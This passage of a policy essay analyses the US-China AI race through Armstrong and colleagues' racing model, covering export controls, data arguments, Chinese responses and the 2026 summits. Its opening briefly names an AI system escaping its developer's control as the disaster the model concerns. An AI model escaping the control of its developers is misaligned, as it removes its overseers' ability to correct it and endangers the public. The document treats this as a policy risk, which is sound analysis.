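Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster harms only the developer that ignored precautions. That assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot that ruins its maker, but not an AI system that escapes its developer's control, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

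The assumption that safety work always slows a company down is also disputed. Some of it improves the product. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop training on human feedback in 2017, and the method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract its first hundred million users. Other precautions, such as months of testing before release, do slow a company down.

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They argue that people overestimate the gains from racing, that haste increases the risks, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If they are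 right, a country may do better to hold back even if it cares only about its own interests.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is only suggestive, because players in a laboratory risk far less than a company or a country does. Still, export controls that push China further behind may also make Chinese developers less careful.

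Nobody has measured e or s for a real company. The model can therefore indicate which way a change pushes, but not how far.

### The data argument in American politics

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American companies still had to be able to innovate in such areas or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook was fighting the Illinois lawsuit over its use of face recognition at the time. A photographer at the hearing captured Zuckerberg's notes, which included a prepared argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

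Chinese firms did benefit from police footage and rank highly in NIST's tests, so the argument had some basis. But this doesn't show that consent rules would have made Western companies fall behind. The French company Idemia got top results while working under Europe's strict privacy law. Facebook closed its face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion people's face templates, citing public concern about the technology.

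Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It wanted the government to treat the security of Americans' data as a national security issue, and it proposed a national resource that would give researchers access to computing power and government datasets. This was a more constructive use of the argument than Zuckerberg's, because the commission responded to a supposed Chinese advantage by proposing better use of American data, without asking for weaker privacy rules.

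By 2025 the argument had moved from user records to text. In March, OpenAI told the White House in a submission on the government's planned AI strategy that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies lost fair use protection, "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI at the time for training on their work.

The claim that losing fair use would have ended the race is partly sound, because Chinese developers run much less risk when they train on pirated Western books. But the race would have continued, since American companies could have paid for licences, as some already did, and would have kept their advantage in chips, which probably matters more. The claim also treats any setback for American developers as a gain for China, although Chinese developers would have had no more text than before.

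The White House strategy *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, claimed that rival countries had moved ahead in collecting scientific data and called for the United States to build the world's largest and best scientific datasets. The strategy did not address copyright, but when Trump presented it, he said that American developers could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, and that China did not do so.

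It is hard to tell how much these arguments changed the law. Samm Sacks thought in 2019 that the myth of a Chinese data advantage was helping opponents of privacy legislation. But domestic disputes also kept Congress from agreeing on a general privacy law, including disputes over whether it should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. Courts decided the fair use cases in copyright on other grounds, so the race with China probably had little influence on those rulings.

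### Those who want to extend the American lead

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July 2026 that American models led Chinese ones by an average of six to nine months. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that he thought the lead could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled American models. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls to protect the lead.

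Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that denying China chips would give the United States and its allies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully while still staying ahead. This is the same reasoning as in the model, where a larger Δ allows a higher safety level.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a different reason for wanting the lead, one that doesn't depend on the race being winner-take-all. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, reports his argument that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A company that finds software flaws first can help repair them before attackers have equally good tools.

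In the model, however, Δ is the gap between the top two teams, and both may be in the same country. Three American companies are at the frontier, so the leader may have a Chinese rival six months behind and an American one a few weeks behind. Increasing the Chinese company's lag to nine months would then do little to reduce the pressure on the leader.

Supporters of export controls can reply that American rivals mind each other's success less than a Chinese rival would. For example, an American rival that trails by 0.1 and has an enmity of 0.2 would not try to overtake unless the leader's safety level exceeded 0.5. A Chinese rival that trails by 0.2 and has an enmity of 1 would try at any level above 0.2. The Chinese company would then be the one limiting the leader's caution, even though it is further behind. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so this example goes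 beyond their model, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

Estimates of the lead can also change quickly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day after Chhabra spoke. Within a week, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, surprising many in Washington. Ryan Fedasiuk told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Some experts had put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. Measured lags have varied much less than these estimates.

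Policymakers had to act on these shifting impressions. Chow describes them as unsure how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. In October the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and in November it restricted Chinese access to chips abroad. The belief that China was catching up probably contributed to both decisions, though officials also had security reasons.

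### Those who call the race exaggerated or self-fulfilling

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of an AI race can do harm even when nobody is racing. It can make each side feel insecure, cut short public debate about how to use AI, and present the other side as an enemy when cooperation might have been possible. If a race does begin, developers may skimp on safety, and the winner may gain dangerous power over everyone else.

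The cold war offers a precedent for exaggerated claims about a rival's lead. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. By September 1961 American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviets had at most about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force in the following years. The false belief made restraint harder to defend, though the build-up also had other causes.

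In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the criticism to AGI. He argued there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to AGI, since its government mostly wanted to apply AI across the economy. But American companies and officials who insist that a race is under way could persuade Beijing to join one.

He is probably right about the emphasis of Chinese policy, since the state's plans mention factories, hospitals and public services far more than any single decisive system. But the 2017 plan also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. DeepSeek has said since 2023 that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. So companies are racing, even if the race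 between governments exists partly because people talk about it.

Racing also makes it harder to find out who is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks more difficult. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge adds to the danger, but they were considering knowledge of capabilities, and they acknowledged that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. Two countries could share how they test a model for dangerous behaviour without revealing how they made it so capable.

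### What Chinese officials say and threaten

Chinese officials reject the view that American restrictions protect a fair lead. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce described threatened sanctions over distillation as typical acts of "AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September the ministry accused the United States of trying to maintain a monopoly in computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The complaint about data reverses the worry of 2018, when Americans feared that China had too much data for anyone to compete with.

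The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. It repeated the threat on 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying China would respond if the United States insisted on going its own way. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry said what China would do.

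China has carried out such threats before. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it greatly extended its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and motors, then suspended the extension after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. By restricting these materials, China can hurt American industry without using its data or AI models.

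Officials on both sides have reasons to exaggerate. A Chinese spokesperson who describes every restriction as an attack on development makes it easier to ask citizens and companies for sacrifices. China's commerce ministry credits Chinese progress to basic research and investment, without mentioning how much American models may have contributed.

### Does denying China chips or data buy time?

Export controls on chips probably slow Chinese developers. Limits on data are likely to slow them less, except perhaps for safeguards against distillation. There are also good reasons unrelated to the race to protect medical records or location data from a foreign government.

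Extra time makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety. In the model the leader always does, because it gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be. Real companies and governments may prefer to keep the lead. At the White House summit in September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. His reasoning reverses Amodei's argument, since it treats the lead as a reason to avoid precautions rather than as a source of time to take them.

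Restrictions can also change how China feels about an American victory. The follower's enmity limits the leader's safety level, because the follower decides whether to take risks to overtake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chip controls increase the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If enmity rises only to 0.6, the safety level increases to about 0.67. Restrictions therefore raise the safety level only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. There is no agreed way to measure enmity.

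The evidence on enmity is indirect. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip the United States licenses for sale to China, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. Beijing wanted to make its own chips well before the American controls of 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to support that goal. If Chinese chipmakers succeed, the United States will lose its main way of slowing China down.

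Reducing enmity is the other way to make the leader safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits, which would leave the losers better off. Nobody has proposed such a promise between China and the United States that either government seems likely to accept. A government can also stop a race to the bottom among companies in its own country by imposing the same rules on all of them, but countries would need agreements with each other to do the same.

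### What the summits produced

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence".

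On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This may be the most useful part of the plan. Participants in the laboratory race responded to their opponent's last move, so evidence that one country tests its models could encourage caution in the other. The two countries could also do this without revealing how close the race is.

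Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but his wording left the scope unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

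The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back.

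Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow the development of commercial models, and Bessent said competition would continue alongside the military agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and disputes over chips remain unresolved. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could define the guardrails or start the next round of restrictions and countermeasures.
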